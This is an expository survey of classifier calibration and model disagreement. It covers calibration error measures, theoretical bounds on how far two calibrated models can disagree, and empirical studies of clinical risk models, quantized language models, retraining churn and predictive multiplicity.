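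Pooling over classes can make a recalibration method look more effective than it is. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on separate data. On ImageNet, this reduced ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, a fall of 78%. The error calculated within each class before averaging fell only from 0.224 to 0.181, or 19%. Most of the apparent improvement came from overconfidence on some classes cancelling underconfidence on others.

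Pooling can hide more miscalibration in the signed gap than in ECE, because positive and negative gaps cancel across the whole test set. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports a pooled signed gap of +0.027 for Laya. But in one group of 270 items, 240 had a confidence above 0.8, and their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.23. In the life-expectancy task of Michael and colleagues, the models were overconfident when the guess had to be within one year (average confidence 34.2%, actual probability 9.6%) and underconfident when it had to be within 20 years (80.5% and 92.0%).

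Reporting the groups separately prevents this, but only for groups the evaluator has thought of. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors may still cancel within a single checkpoint.

### The other classes

Even comparing two models' confidence on each input can miss disagreement, because the models can be equally confident in different classes. Suppose they give the same image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for cat, dog and toad. Both have confidence 0.7, but the first predicts cat and the second predicts dog. The total variation between the two probability vectors is 0.5, because half of the probability has moved from cat to dog.

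Two models can also predict the same class with the same confidence and still differ in a way that affects decisions. Pavlovic describes two models that classify images as containing a person, an animal or no creature. Both give "no creature" the same probability, but they divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". A self-driving car might need to react differently to the two outputs, but ECE does not distinguish between them.

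One fix is to check every class. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* proposes static calibration error (SCE), which bins the probabilities for each class separately, calculates the average gap for each class, and averages these over the classes. The spam filter from the earlier example has an ECE of 0 but an SCE of 0.1. A variant called adaptive calibration error uses bins with equal numbers of predictions. With hundreds of classes, most of the probabilities are close to 0 and can dominate the average, so some versions exclude those below a threshold such as 0.01.

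A stricter test uses the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% should be cats, 20% dogs and 10% toads. Few inputs in a test set share a vector, so bins work poorly. Berta and colleagues train a second model to predict the true class from the first model's probabilities, then use its corrections on new inputs to estimate the calibration error. They tested this on 168 classifiers with three or more classes, using simulated labels so that they knew the true error. Their estimate was typically about 70% of the true value, while the only earlier method they tested for such vectors typically gave more than twice the true value.

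### The repairs on the photo-and-sketch example

In the photo-and-sketch example, models A and B are both calibrated but are confident on opposite types of picture. With cats and dogs equally common and equally hard within each type, the repairs give these results:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error averaged over classes (SCE) | 0 | 0 |
| Variable-based calibration error for picture type | 0 | 0 |
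| Mean confidence on photos | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean confidence on sketches | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Calculating ECE separately for each model does not show the disagreement, because ECE is 0 for both. Checking the calibration of the whole probability vector does not show it either, because with two classes the probability of "cat" determines the probability of "dog".

The two models have the same grouping loss, though this is less obvious because grouping loss depends on the unknown true probabilities. For the event "this picture shows a cat", both models have a Brier score of 0.165 and a calibration loss of 0. The irreducible loss depends only on the pictures, so it is the same for both models. The grouping loss is the rest of the Brier score, so it must be the same too. If every picture clearly shows a cat or a dog, the irreducible loss is 0 and both models have a grouping loss of 0.165. Even an evaluator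 who could measure the grouping loss exactly would find no difference between the models.

Kelly and Smyth's variable-based calibration comes closest to revealing the disagreement, but its error is 0 for both models because each is calibrated on photos and on sketches. The difference appears only in the mean confidences used to calculate that error. Plotting them by picture type shows that the models are confident on different pictures.

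This works only if the evaluator chooses the right feature. If the evaluator sorts the pictures into large and small files, and half of each group is photos and half is sketches, both models have a mean confidence of 0.75 in both groups. The decision tree of Perez-Lebel and colleagues finds features automatically, but it takes inputs to which one model gives the same confidence and divides them by differences in that model's accuracy. All the pictures on which model A has a confidence of 0.9 are photos, so the tree could not use picture type to divide them.

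Scoring each model separately on groups of inputs helps only if the groups are defined by the feature on which the two models differ. Using more features makes this more likely, but within any group of two or more inputs, the models can still assign the same set of confidence values to different inputs. If each group contains only one input, comparing the models group by group is a paired comparison.

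## What calibration does imply about disagreement

The two calibrated models in the photo-and-sketch example differ in confidence on every picture. But calibration does limit disagreement when two models give probabilities for the same event, such as "this picture shows a cat" or "this patient has the disease", and both are calibrated for that event.

### One group of inputs has one event rate

Suppose two models estimate the probability that a picture shows a cat. Model A gives 0.9 to each of 100 photos and 0.6 to each of 100 sketches. Model B gives 0.6 to each photo and 0.9 to each sketch. If A is calibrated, 90 of the photos show cats, but if B is calibrated, only 60 do, so the models can't both be calibrated.

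This contradiction does not arise in the original photo-and-sketch example because the confidences refer to different events. On the photos, 0.9 is the probability that A's answer is right and 0.6 is the probability that B's answer is right, and the two models often give different answers. Their probabilities for "cat" are also calibrated, but neither model gives every photo the same probability. A gives 0.9 to the photos it labels as cats and 0.1 to the others, B gives 0.6 and 0.4, and they label different sets of photos as cats.

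Burdzy and Pitman (2019) prove a general version of this in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*. Two models cannot both be calibrated for an event if one gives probabilities below 0.4 on exactly the inputs where the other gives probabilities above 0.6, because the event's rate on those inputs would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. The same holds for any two ranges that do not overlap.

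In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a related result, the agreement theorem. It states that two people who start with the same beliefs cannot end up with different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) extends this to groups that only partly overlap. Suppose two calibrated models each score 100 inputs, with model A giving 0.9 to all of its inputs and model B giving 0.6 to all of its own. The event happens on 90 inputs in A's group and 60 in B's. At least 30 of those 90 must therefore lie outside B's group, so the two groups can share at most 70 inputs.

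Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed in 1995 that this check is also sufficient. If a joint distribution of two models' probabilities passes it for every choice of groups, two calibrated models could have produced that distribution.

### The two-feature example

Calibrated models can still disagree a lot if they use different information. Suppose the risk of an event depends on two independent features of each input, u and v, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risk is 0.9 if both are 1, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is.

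Model A uses only u. Among inputs with u = 1, half have a risk of 0.9 and half have a risk of 0.5, so the event happens on 70% of them. Among inputs with u = 0, it happens on 30%. Model A is therefore calibrated if it gives 0.7 when u = 1 and 0.3 when u = 0. Model B does the same with v:

| u | v | Share of inputs | True risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
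| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models give the event a probability of 0.7 on half of the inputs and 0.3 on the other half, so the histograms of their probabilities are identical. Their confidence histograms are also identical, with a single bar at 0.7, because a probability of 0.3 that the event happens is a probability of 0.7 that it does not. Both models are right 70% of the time and have an ECE of 0. But on half of the inputs, their probabilities differ by 0.4 and they predict different classes.

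Two calibrated models that forecast the same event need not give positively correlated probabilities. In this example the correlation is 0 because u and v are independent. Arieli and colleagues show that the correlation can even be negative. They consider two calibrated models that each give half of the inputs a probability r above 0.5 and the other half 1 − r. Such models must give the same probability on at least a fraction 2r − 1 of the inputs.

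To see why, compare the inputs to which A gives r with those to which B gives 1 − r. Each group is half of the test set. Inputs in A's group where the event happens make up r/2 of the test set, and those in B's group make up (1 − r)/2. The difference, r − 1/2, must come from inputs in A's group but not in B's, to which both models give r. Both models therefore give r on at least r − 1/2 of the test set. By the same argument, they both give 1 − r on at least another r − 1/2.

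For r = 0.7, the models can differ on at most 60% of the inputs, slightly more than in the two-feature example. The limit falls to 20% for r = 0.9 and 2% for r = 0.99.

### The average gap

Burdzy and Pitman call two people's probabilities for an event coherent if each is the correct probability given the information that person has. The people may have different information, but they must start from the same prior. This is mathematically equivalent to both probabilities being calibrated for the event, so results about coherent opinions apply to calibrated classifiers.

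Let p be the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Burdzy and Pitman prove that the average gap between two calibrated probabilities x and y is limited by

mean of |x − y| ≤ 2p(1 − p)

The proof uses Lester Dubins and Jim Pitman's 1980 result that the larger of the two probabilities on each input, averaged over all inputs, is at most p(2 − p). The gap on any input is twice the larger probability minus the sum of both. Calibration makes each model's probabilities average p, so the average gap is at most 2p(2 − p) − 2p = 2p(1 − p).

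| Base rate | Largest possible average gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.02 |

The average gap reaches this limit when one model gives every input the base rate and the other gives every input the correct probability of 1 or 0. Those two models have very different histograms, but models with identical histograms can also reach the limit. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of photos and sketches, and cats make up half of each. Model A gives every photo the correct probability of 1 or 0 for "cat" and gives every sketch 0.5. Model B does the reverse. Both models are calibrated and their histograms are identical, but their probabilities differ by 0.5 on every picture, the largest average gap that calibration allows.

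The limit is much stricter for rare events. With a base rate of 1%, two calibrated models can differ by at most 0.02 on average, so they can differ by 0.5 or more on at most 4% of the inputs. If the event is a rare disease, that 4% could still include every patient who has it.

### Nearly opposite probabilities

For base rates near 50%, the average says little about extreme disagreement, where one model gives a probability close to 0 and the other a probability close to 1. Mathematicians have studied how often this can happen. For d below 1/2, two calibrated probabilities differ by at least 1 − d on at most a share

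2d / (1 + d)

of the inputs, whatever the base rate. An early result gave a limit of 5d for small d, and Pitman lowered it to 2d. Burdzy and Pitman proved the exact limit for models that use only two different probabilities each, and Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, proved it for all calibrated models.

Burdzy and Pal's proof is long, but Pitman's proof of the slightly weaker limit 2d takes only a few steps. A gap of at least 1 − d requires one probability to be at most d and the other to be at least 1 − d. Consider the inputs where A gives at most d and B gives at least 1 − d:

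- The event happens on few of them, because it happens on at most a fraction d of all the inputs to which A gives at most d.
- The event also fails to happen on few of them, because it fails to happen on at most a fraction d of all the inputs to which B gives at least 1 − d.

Every input in the group belongs to one of these two cases, so the group's share of the test set is at most d times the sum of the share where A's probability is low and the share where B's is high. By the same argument, the share of inputs where A is high and B is low is at most d times the sum of the share where A is high and the share where B is low. No input can have both a low and a high probability from the same model, so these four shares add up to at most 2, and the two groups together make up at most 2d of the test set.

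An example with only three kinds of input reaches the exact limit. For d = 0.1, it needs 110 inputs:

| Inputs | Model A | Model B | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | always |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | never |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 | never |

Suppose two models each score the same 110 inputs. Each model gives 0.9 to 100 of them, and the event happens on 90 of those 100. Each gives 0 to the other ten, where the event never happens, and no input gets 0 from both models. Both models are therefore calibrated and have the same histogram, but they differ by 0.9 on 20 of the 110 inputs, or 18.2% (2 × 0.1 / 1.1).

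Cichomski and Petrov (2022), in *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy–Pitman conjecture*, found the corresponding limit for two models whose probabilities are statistically independent, as in the two-feature example. It is 2d(1 − d), hardly lower than the general limit when d is small:

| Gap of at least | Any two calibrated models | Statistically independent probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57.1% of inputs | 48.0% |
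| 0.8 | 33.3% | 32.0% |
| 0.9 | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The general limit drops abruptly once the gap exceeds 0.5. Two calibrated models can differ by exactly 0.5 on every input, as in the last version of the photo-and-sketch example, but by 0.51 or more on at most 66% of inputs.

Calibration allows more disagreement when there are more models. *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) gives a new proof of Burdzy and Pal's result and extends it to n models. The highest and lowest of the n probabilities can differ by at least 1 − d on up to nd / (1 + d) of the inputs, or on all inputs if that fraction exceeds 1. For a gap of at least 0.9, the limit is 27% of inputs with three models and 91% with ten.

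Pitman's argument also gives a limit on confident disagreement based on ordinary ECE, which measures calibration for the predicted class. If two models give different answers to an input, at least one of them is wrong. A model with an ECE of 0 is wrong on at most a fraction d of the inputs on which its confidence is at least 1 − d. Two such models can therefore give different answers, both with confidence of at least 1 − d, on at most a fraction 2d of all inputs. This limit holds for any number of classes.

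If ECE is not 0, the limit rises by the sum of the two models' ECE values, provided that 1 − d is a bin edge. With d = 0.1 and an ECE of 0.05 for each model, the two models could give different answers with confidence of at least 0.9 on up to 30% of the inputs. The actual share could be as low as 0, and ECE does not show where in this range it lies.

### The squared gap and near-certain models

Calibration also limits the mean squared gap between the two models' probabilities. Let x and y be the models' probabilities for the event on an input, and let z be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The variance of z is s = p(1 − p), where p is the overall probability of the event. Suppose x and y have the same variance σ², as they must if their histograms are identical.

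Calibration determines how each model's probabilities covary with the outcome z. Among inputs where the first model's probability x is 0.7, for example, z averages 0.7. The average of xz therefore equals the average of x², so the covariance of x and z equals the variance of x. The same reasoning applies to the second model's probability y, and both covariances with z are σ². Only c, the covariance of x and y, depends on how the two models' outputs are paired.

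No quantity can have a negative variance. For any number k, the variance of x + y − kz is

2σ² + 2c − 4kσ² + k²s ≥ 0

The left side is smallest when k = 2σ²/s, and the inequality then becomes c ≥ 2σ⁴/s − σ². (This amounts to requiring that the covariance matrix of x, y and z be nonnegative.) Since x and y have the same mean, their mean squared gap is 2σ² − 2c. Substituting the smallest possible c gives

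mean of (x − y)² ≤ 4σ²(1 − σ²/s)

If the models had matching histograms but were not calibrated, the limit would be 4σ², which they would reach if their probabilities had a correlation of −1. Calibration lowers the limit to 4σ²(1 − σ²/s) and means that the correlation is at least 2σ²/s − 1.

The ratio σ²/s is 0 for a model that gives every input the base rate, and 1 for a calibrated model that is always certain. With a base rate of 50%, it limits the typical gap (the square root of the mean squared gap) as follows:

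| σ²/s | Largest typical gap | Lowest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Two calibrated models that are nearly certain on almost every input must give nearly the same predictions on most inputs, because both are nearly always right. Calibrated models whose probabilities hardly vary can't disagree much either, because both stay close to the base rate. Calibrated models can disagree most between these extremes, when they have useful but incomplete information.

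*Coherent distributions* (Kravchenko, 2024) describes the geometry behind such limits. After subtracting the base rate, one can treat the outcome and each model's probabilities as arrows from the same point, with lengths equal to their standard deviations. If a model is calibrated, the tip of its arrow lies on the sphere whose diameter is the outcome's arrow. The tips for calibrated models with equal variance lie on one circle around that diameter, and two tips are furthest apart when they are on opposite sides of the circle. As the models become more certain, the circle moves towards the tip of the outcome's arrow and shrinks to a point.

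The limit is largest when σ² = s/2, where it equals p(1 − p). Arieli and colleagues prove that no two calibrated models can have a larger mean squared gap, even if their variances differ. The models that are each certain on one type of picture and give 0.5 to the other reach this maximum, with a mean squared gap of 0.25.

Not every pair of calibrated models can reach the limit for its variance. In the two-feature example, σ² is 0.04 and s is 0.25, so the limit is 0.134. The mean squared gap is only 0.08, because the probabilities differ by 0.4 on half of the inputs. Calibrated models that give only 0.7 and 0.3 can differ on at most 60% of the inputs, which would raise the gap to 0.096, still below the limit.

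### Why two training runs disagree about as often as they err

These results give upper limits on disagreement, and two calibrated models may agree completely. One experimental finding seems to go further and let us predict the flip rate from a single model's error rate. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of networks on separate data sets of the same size. If each network had a test error of, say, 10%, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the test inputs, but they actually disagreed on about 10%.

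Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training examples. One might expect such networks to make mostly the same errors and rarely disagree. These are the averages for a ResNet with 18 layers, trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100:

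| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The researchers also varied settings such as network width and depth, and repeated the tests on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number images. For runs with different training data, the test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the flip rate. For runs with the same data, it was 1 to 1.3 times the flip rate. Settings that slightly changed the error also changed the flip rate.

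The match between error and disagreement was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four types (photos, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, error and disagreement were approximately equal except when networks trained on photos were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photos.

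Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern by calibration. Imagine training the same kind of network a very large number of times. For each input, let q be the share of runs that predict class 1 rather than class 0. This is the ensemble's vote share. Two runs chosen at random disagree on the input if one predicts 1 and the other 0, which happens with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Now take all the inputs with the same vote share q, and suppose that the vote share is calibrated, so that a fraction q of these inputs truly belong to class 1. A randomly chosen run is wrong on each of those with probability 1 − q. The remaining fraction 1 − q belong to class 0, and the run is wrong on each of them with probability q. The average error is

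q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The two rates are equal for every q, so they are also equal over the whole test set. For example, if 80% of the runs vote for class 1 on each input in a group, both rates are 32% for that group. The rates can still differ on individual inputs. In this group, the disagreement rate is 32% on every input, but the error rate is 20% on inputs from class 1 and 80% on inputs from class 0. The error rates average to 32% because calibration implies that 80% of the group belongs to class 1.

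For more than two classes, Jiang and colleagues prove the same equality under a condition they call class-aggregated calibration. Among all combinations of an input and a class with vote share q, the class must be correct in a fraction q of them. If this condition holds only approximately, error and disagreement differ by at most the average calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this limit was 0.044 and the actual difference was 0.012 for runs that differed in both data and starting weights. For runs that differed only in data order, the limit was 0.101 and the actual difference was 0.033.

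### What the equality requires

Even with the equality, one model's histogram and ECE are not enough to infer disagreement. The equality requires the vote share to be calibrated, and computing a vote share means running many models on the same inputs and counting their answers to each one, which already produces matched data.

Two training procedures can produce models with the same confidence histogram and ECE but very different rates of disagreement. Suppose that under the first procedure, 80% of runs vote for one class on each input and 20% for the other, and the majority class is correct 80% of the time. Each run is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The second procedure has no randomness, so every run returns the same network, which is also right 68% of the time. If all the models give every answer a confidence of 0.68, they all have the same histogram and an ECE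 of 0. Yet two runs of the first procedure disagree on 32% of the inputs, while two runs of the second never disagree. The second procedure's vote share is always 0 or 1 and is badly miscalibrated, but detecting this requires comparing several runs.

The equality also applies only to random pairs of runs from one training procedure, not to two models with different designs or different information. In the two-feature example, each model is wrong on 30% of the inputs, but the two disagree on 50%.

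Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to a single calibrated network if its answers are drawn at random according to its probabilities. Two answers drawn this way for the same input disagree as often as one drawn answer is wrong. But this rate describes only how often the network disagrees with itself, so it gives no information about what another network would answer.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem explains less than it seems to. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities. Class-aggregated calibration is such a strong assumption that the equality follows from it almost immediately.

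They also point out that an ECE of 0, even for the ensemble, does not guarantee that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, because ECE checks only the predicted class. Suppose that for each image in a group, 60% of the runs vote for cat and 40% for dog, but 60% of the images show cats and 40% show toads. The ensemble predicts cat with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Two random runs disagree with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. A random run is right only if it votes for cat and the image shows a cat, so its error rate is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

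Kirsch and Gal tested whether the required calibration holds in practice. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same classes. In both tests, calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate. The empirical pattern therefore seems real, but calibration does not fully explain it.

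Their main practical objection is that the method is circular. It is meant to estimate a model's error on new data without labels, by counting how often two runs disagree. But the estimate is guaranteed only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires labels, which one could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. The objection does not apply to measuring disagreement itself, which requires only both models' answers to the same inputs.

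## How much models with similar scores disagree in practice

To measure how much real models with similar scores disagree, we have to compare them on the same inputs. Most studies that have done this compared models matched on accuracy or a similar score, but models with equal accuracy can differ in calibration. For example, if two models are both right on 75% of inputs, and one always has a confidence of 0.75 while the other always has 0.95, their ECEs are 0 and 0.20.

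### Clinical risk scores

Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, compared 19 models that estimated a patient's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, using the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England. Twelve were families of machine learning models, such as neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees). The other seven were statistical models, including QRISK3, a version of the calculator that English doctors use to decide who should get statins. All but one used the same patient features, so their disagreement was not due to different information, unlike the disagreement in the two-feature example.

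The models were about equally good at ranking patients. Their C statistic, another name for the AUROC, here for predicting the disease, was about 0.87. But they gave the same patients very different risks. These are the ranges for patients whose risk was about 10% according to QRISK3:

| Model | Predicted risk for these patients |
|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 9.5% to 10.5% |
| Logistic regression | 2.2% to 5.8% |
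| Neural network | 2.4% to 7.2% |
| Random forest | 2.9% to 9.2% |
| Random forest from another software package | 3.1% to 9.3% |

Li and colleagues also counted how many patients would cross a treatment threshold of 7.5%. Of the 223,815 patients above it under QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below it under another model. Of the 691,664 at or below it, 13.6% would rise above it.

Part of this gap is a systematic shift. Many patients move away or die before the ten years are over, which is called censoring. QRISK3 accounts for this, but many common machine learning models do not. Tjeerd van Staa, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Manchester's *‘Revolutionary’ algorithms underestimate risk to patients* (2020) that these models treat a patient registered for a few months as if they had stayed healthy for ten years. This lowers the predicted risks, and the effect can be large in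 these data because only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients remained after the researchers removed those lost to follow-up.

The models were therefore not equally well calibrated, although the paper's abstract describes their calibration as similar. The abstract's description is based on Brier scores of about 0.03 for all the models, but such errors barely change the Brier score when the event is rare. If 3% of patients develop a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 3% has a Brier score of 0.0291, and one that gives everyone 1% has a score of 0.0295. The problem is clearer in the paper's calibration plot, where the models that ignored censoring predicted risks below the observed risks. The predictions also rule out equal calibration, because two calibrated models must have the same average risk, and the neural network's risks were lower than QRISK3's for almost everyone.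 The middle 95% of the differences ran from −23.2 to +0.1 percentage points.

But a shift alone cannot explain how wide the ranges are. If the neural network had halved every QRISK3 risk, the patients in the table would have had risks between 4.75% and 5.25%. Their range was almost ten times as wide. Doubling the network's risks to undo the shift would give 4.8% to 14.4%, so some of these patients would still be below the 7.5% threshold and others far above it. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis without the censored patients and found that this changed the size of the predicted risks but not how much they varied.

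The models disagreed least about low-risk patients and most about high-risk ones, for whom disagreement matters most for treatment. The C statistic is a poor guide to this disagreement because it uses only the order of the risks. Ranking two patients with risks of 1% and 1.5% in the wrong order can lower it as much as doing so for two patients with risks of 10% and 20%, and most patients have low risks.

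### Compressed language models

Developers who compress a language model want the smaller copy to behave like the original, and they usually check this by comparing accuracy. In the main comparison in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization methods to a 16-bit model and tested the copies on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which stored the weights at 8 bits but kept the intermediate results at 16, changed very few answers.

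Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. They do not count questions on which the original and the copy choose different wrong answers. Including those would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%, so a flip rate of 10% would become 12% to 14%.

More answers flipped on harder tasks. With one 4-bit method, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU, which consists of exam questions, but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, which consists of math word problems, 12% to 30% flipped with 8-bit and 4-bit versions of that method. Larger models tended to have fewer flips, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 still had 3% to 8% at 4 bits.

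Dutta and colleagues explain why accuracy hardly changes by the margin, the difference in probability between the two most probable options. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer with a small margin, and wrong answers have smaller margins. Wrong answers therefore change more often, which helps offset the fact that only some of those changes land on the correct option, while every change to a right answer makes it wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. Quantization to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

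Suppose a model with these rates gets 60% of the questions right. Quantization turns 3.0% of all its answers from right to wrong. It also changes the model's wrong answers on 5.3% of the questions. If 40% of those changes are to the correct option, 2.1% of all answers go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, but 5.1% of the answers have flipped between right and wrong.

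The copies with many flips did significantly worse than the originals on MT-Bench, a test of free-form conversation, so some of the flips accompanied a loss of quality that multiple-choice accuracy did not show. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough if users' tasks closely resemble the benchmark.

*One Model, Two Precisions* reports a closer match in accuracy. Its authors, Mohammed Nayeem Khan and Allan Kevin T, asked two small Qwen3 models 8,398 multiple-choice questions and counted every changed answer, including changes between wrong options:

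| Copy | Accuracy, 0.6 billion parameters | Answers changed from 8-bit copy | Accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters | Answers changed from 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 49.5% | – | 67.5% | – |
| 6-bit | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5-bit | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |

For the smaller model, the 6-bit copy was slightly more accurate than the 8-bit copy but gave a different answer to almost one question in six. Some of this may be because the model's answers change easily, since even the 8-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of the questions. The 8-bit copy had an ECE of 0.181 before correction. The paper gives no ECE for the 6-bit copy, so we know the two copies had similar accuracy but not whether they had similar calibration.

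Rababah and colleagues found far more disagreement on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, but quantization is probably not the main reason. Vicuna-7B and its 6-bit copy were both right on only 29.4% of the questions. Each had an accuracy of 52%, so exactly one of them was right on 45.2%. Two unrelated models with this accuracy would both be right on about 27%, so the original and its copy overlapped hardly more than by chance. If lost precision were the cause, disagreement should grow as the number of bits falls, but it hardly does. Exactly one model was right on 45.6% of the questions for the 8-bit copy and 47.2% for the 2-bit copy.

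On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 45.7% and a copy compressed to 6 bits had 47.6%. Exactly one of the two was right on 6.1% of the questions. The results on ARC, a set of science questions, are less plausible. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits and then stayed almost constant down to 3 bits, so the researchers may have scored the original models differently from the compressed ones.

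The paper also reports a "flip rate" of 31.8% between Mistral-7B and a copy on ARC, which it gets by subtracting their 68.2% overlap from 100%. That rate includes questions that both models got wrong. Exactly one model was right on only 15.4% of the questions.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

Khan and Kevin T tested disagreement as an error signal by using the 6-bit copy to check the 8-bit copy's answers. Their disagreement score was one minus the probability that the 6-bit copy gave to the 8-bit copy's answer. They compared this score with the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which can be calculated without a second copy. Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out.

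For the smaller model, the disagreement score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.684, against 0.682 for entropy, a difference indistinguishable from zero. For the larger model, the values were 0.766 and 0.767. The two scores ranked the smaller model's questions in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.832, so the disagreement score was mostly high where the 8-bit copy was already uncertain. Combining the disagreement measures with the 8-bit copy's confidence raised the AUROC to 0.691. Recording only whether the answer changed gave an AUROC of 0.553.

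Two examples from *One Model, Two Precisions* show why a large drop in probability between two copies of a model is only a weak sign that the answer is wrong. On a question about the philosopher Mill, the 8-bit copy gave a wrong answer with confidence 0.894, and the 6-bit copy gave that answer a probability of 0.361. On a question about water vapour in rising air, the 8-bit copy gave the right answer with confidence 0.816, and the 6-bit copy gave that answer a probability of 0.309. The probability fell by more than 0.5 both times, but only the first answer was wrong.

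The more heavily compressed 3-bit copy was a worse check, and the disagreement score based on it had an AUROC of 0.472, slightly worse than random. That copy answered only 24.6% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Asking the 8-bit copy the same question again with the options reordered worked better than using any of the compressed copies, with an AUROC of 0.732.

### Retraining and churn

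Retraining a model after a minor change, or no change at all, can also alter its predictions. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) calls this prediction churn. Churn can disrupt a service that depends on the model, even if the new version is just as accurate.

The paper measured churn by training the same network twice on Criteo, an advertising dataset, and taking the average absolute difference between the two networks' predictions. Codistillation, which trains two copies at the same time and pushes each towards the other's predictions, reduced this difference by 35%. Averaging the predictions of two networks reduced it by about as much, but required running both networks to make each prediction, while codistillation required only one.

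In the CIFAR-10 tests by Jiang and colleagues, two networks that differed only in the order of their training data disagreed on about 30% of the images. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) lists several causes of this kind of disagreement, called churn: the random grouping of training examples into batches, the random starting weights, data preprocessing and the hardware. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that many factors that cause churn are also crucial for good performance, so developers can't simply remove them all.

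Churn is less likely on inputs where both versions are confident. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves a form of this, and also shows that churn becomes less likely as the two versions' probability vectors get closer. Both conditions depend on the two versions' outputs on the same input.

Some methods that improve a single model's predictions do little to stabilise them. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared several such methods on three splits of the data into training and test sets. Bagging, which trains several models on random resamples of the training data and combines them, reduced churn in every split. Deep ensembles, which combine networks trained from different random starting weights, did not reduce it consistently. That makes sense if much of the churn comes from the choice of training examples, because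 a deep ensemble averages over starting weights but not over data.

Churn concerns one model and its replacement. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) connects it to the broader question of how much predictions vary across all the models that perform almost as well as the current one, any of which might replace it.

### Predictive multiplicity

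*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines predictive multiplicity as competing models performing almost equally well but making conflicting predictions. It measures this with ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one competing model, and discrepancy, the largest share whose prediction changes when switching to a single competing model.

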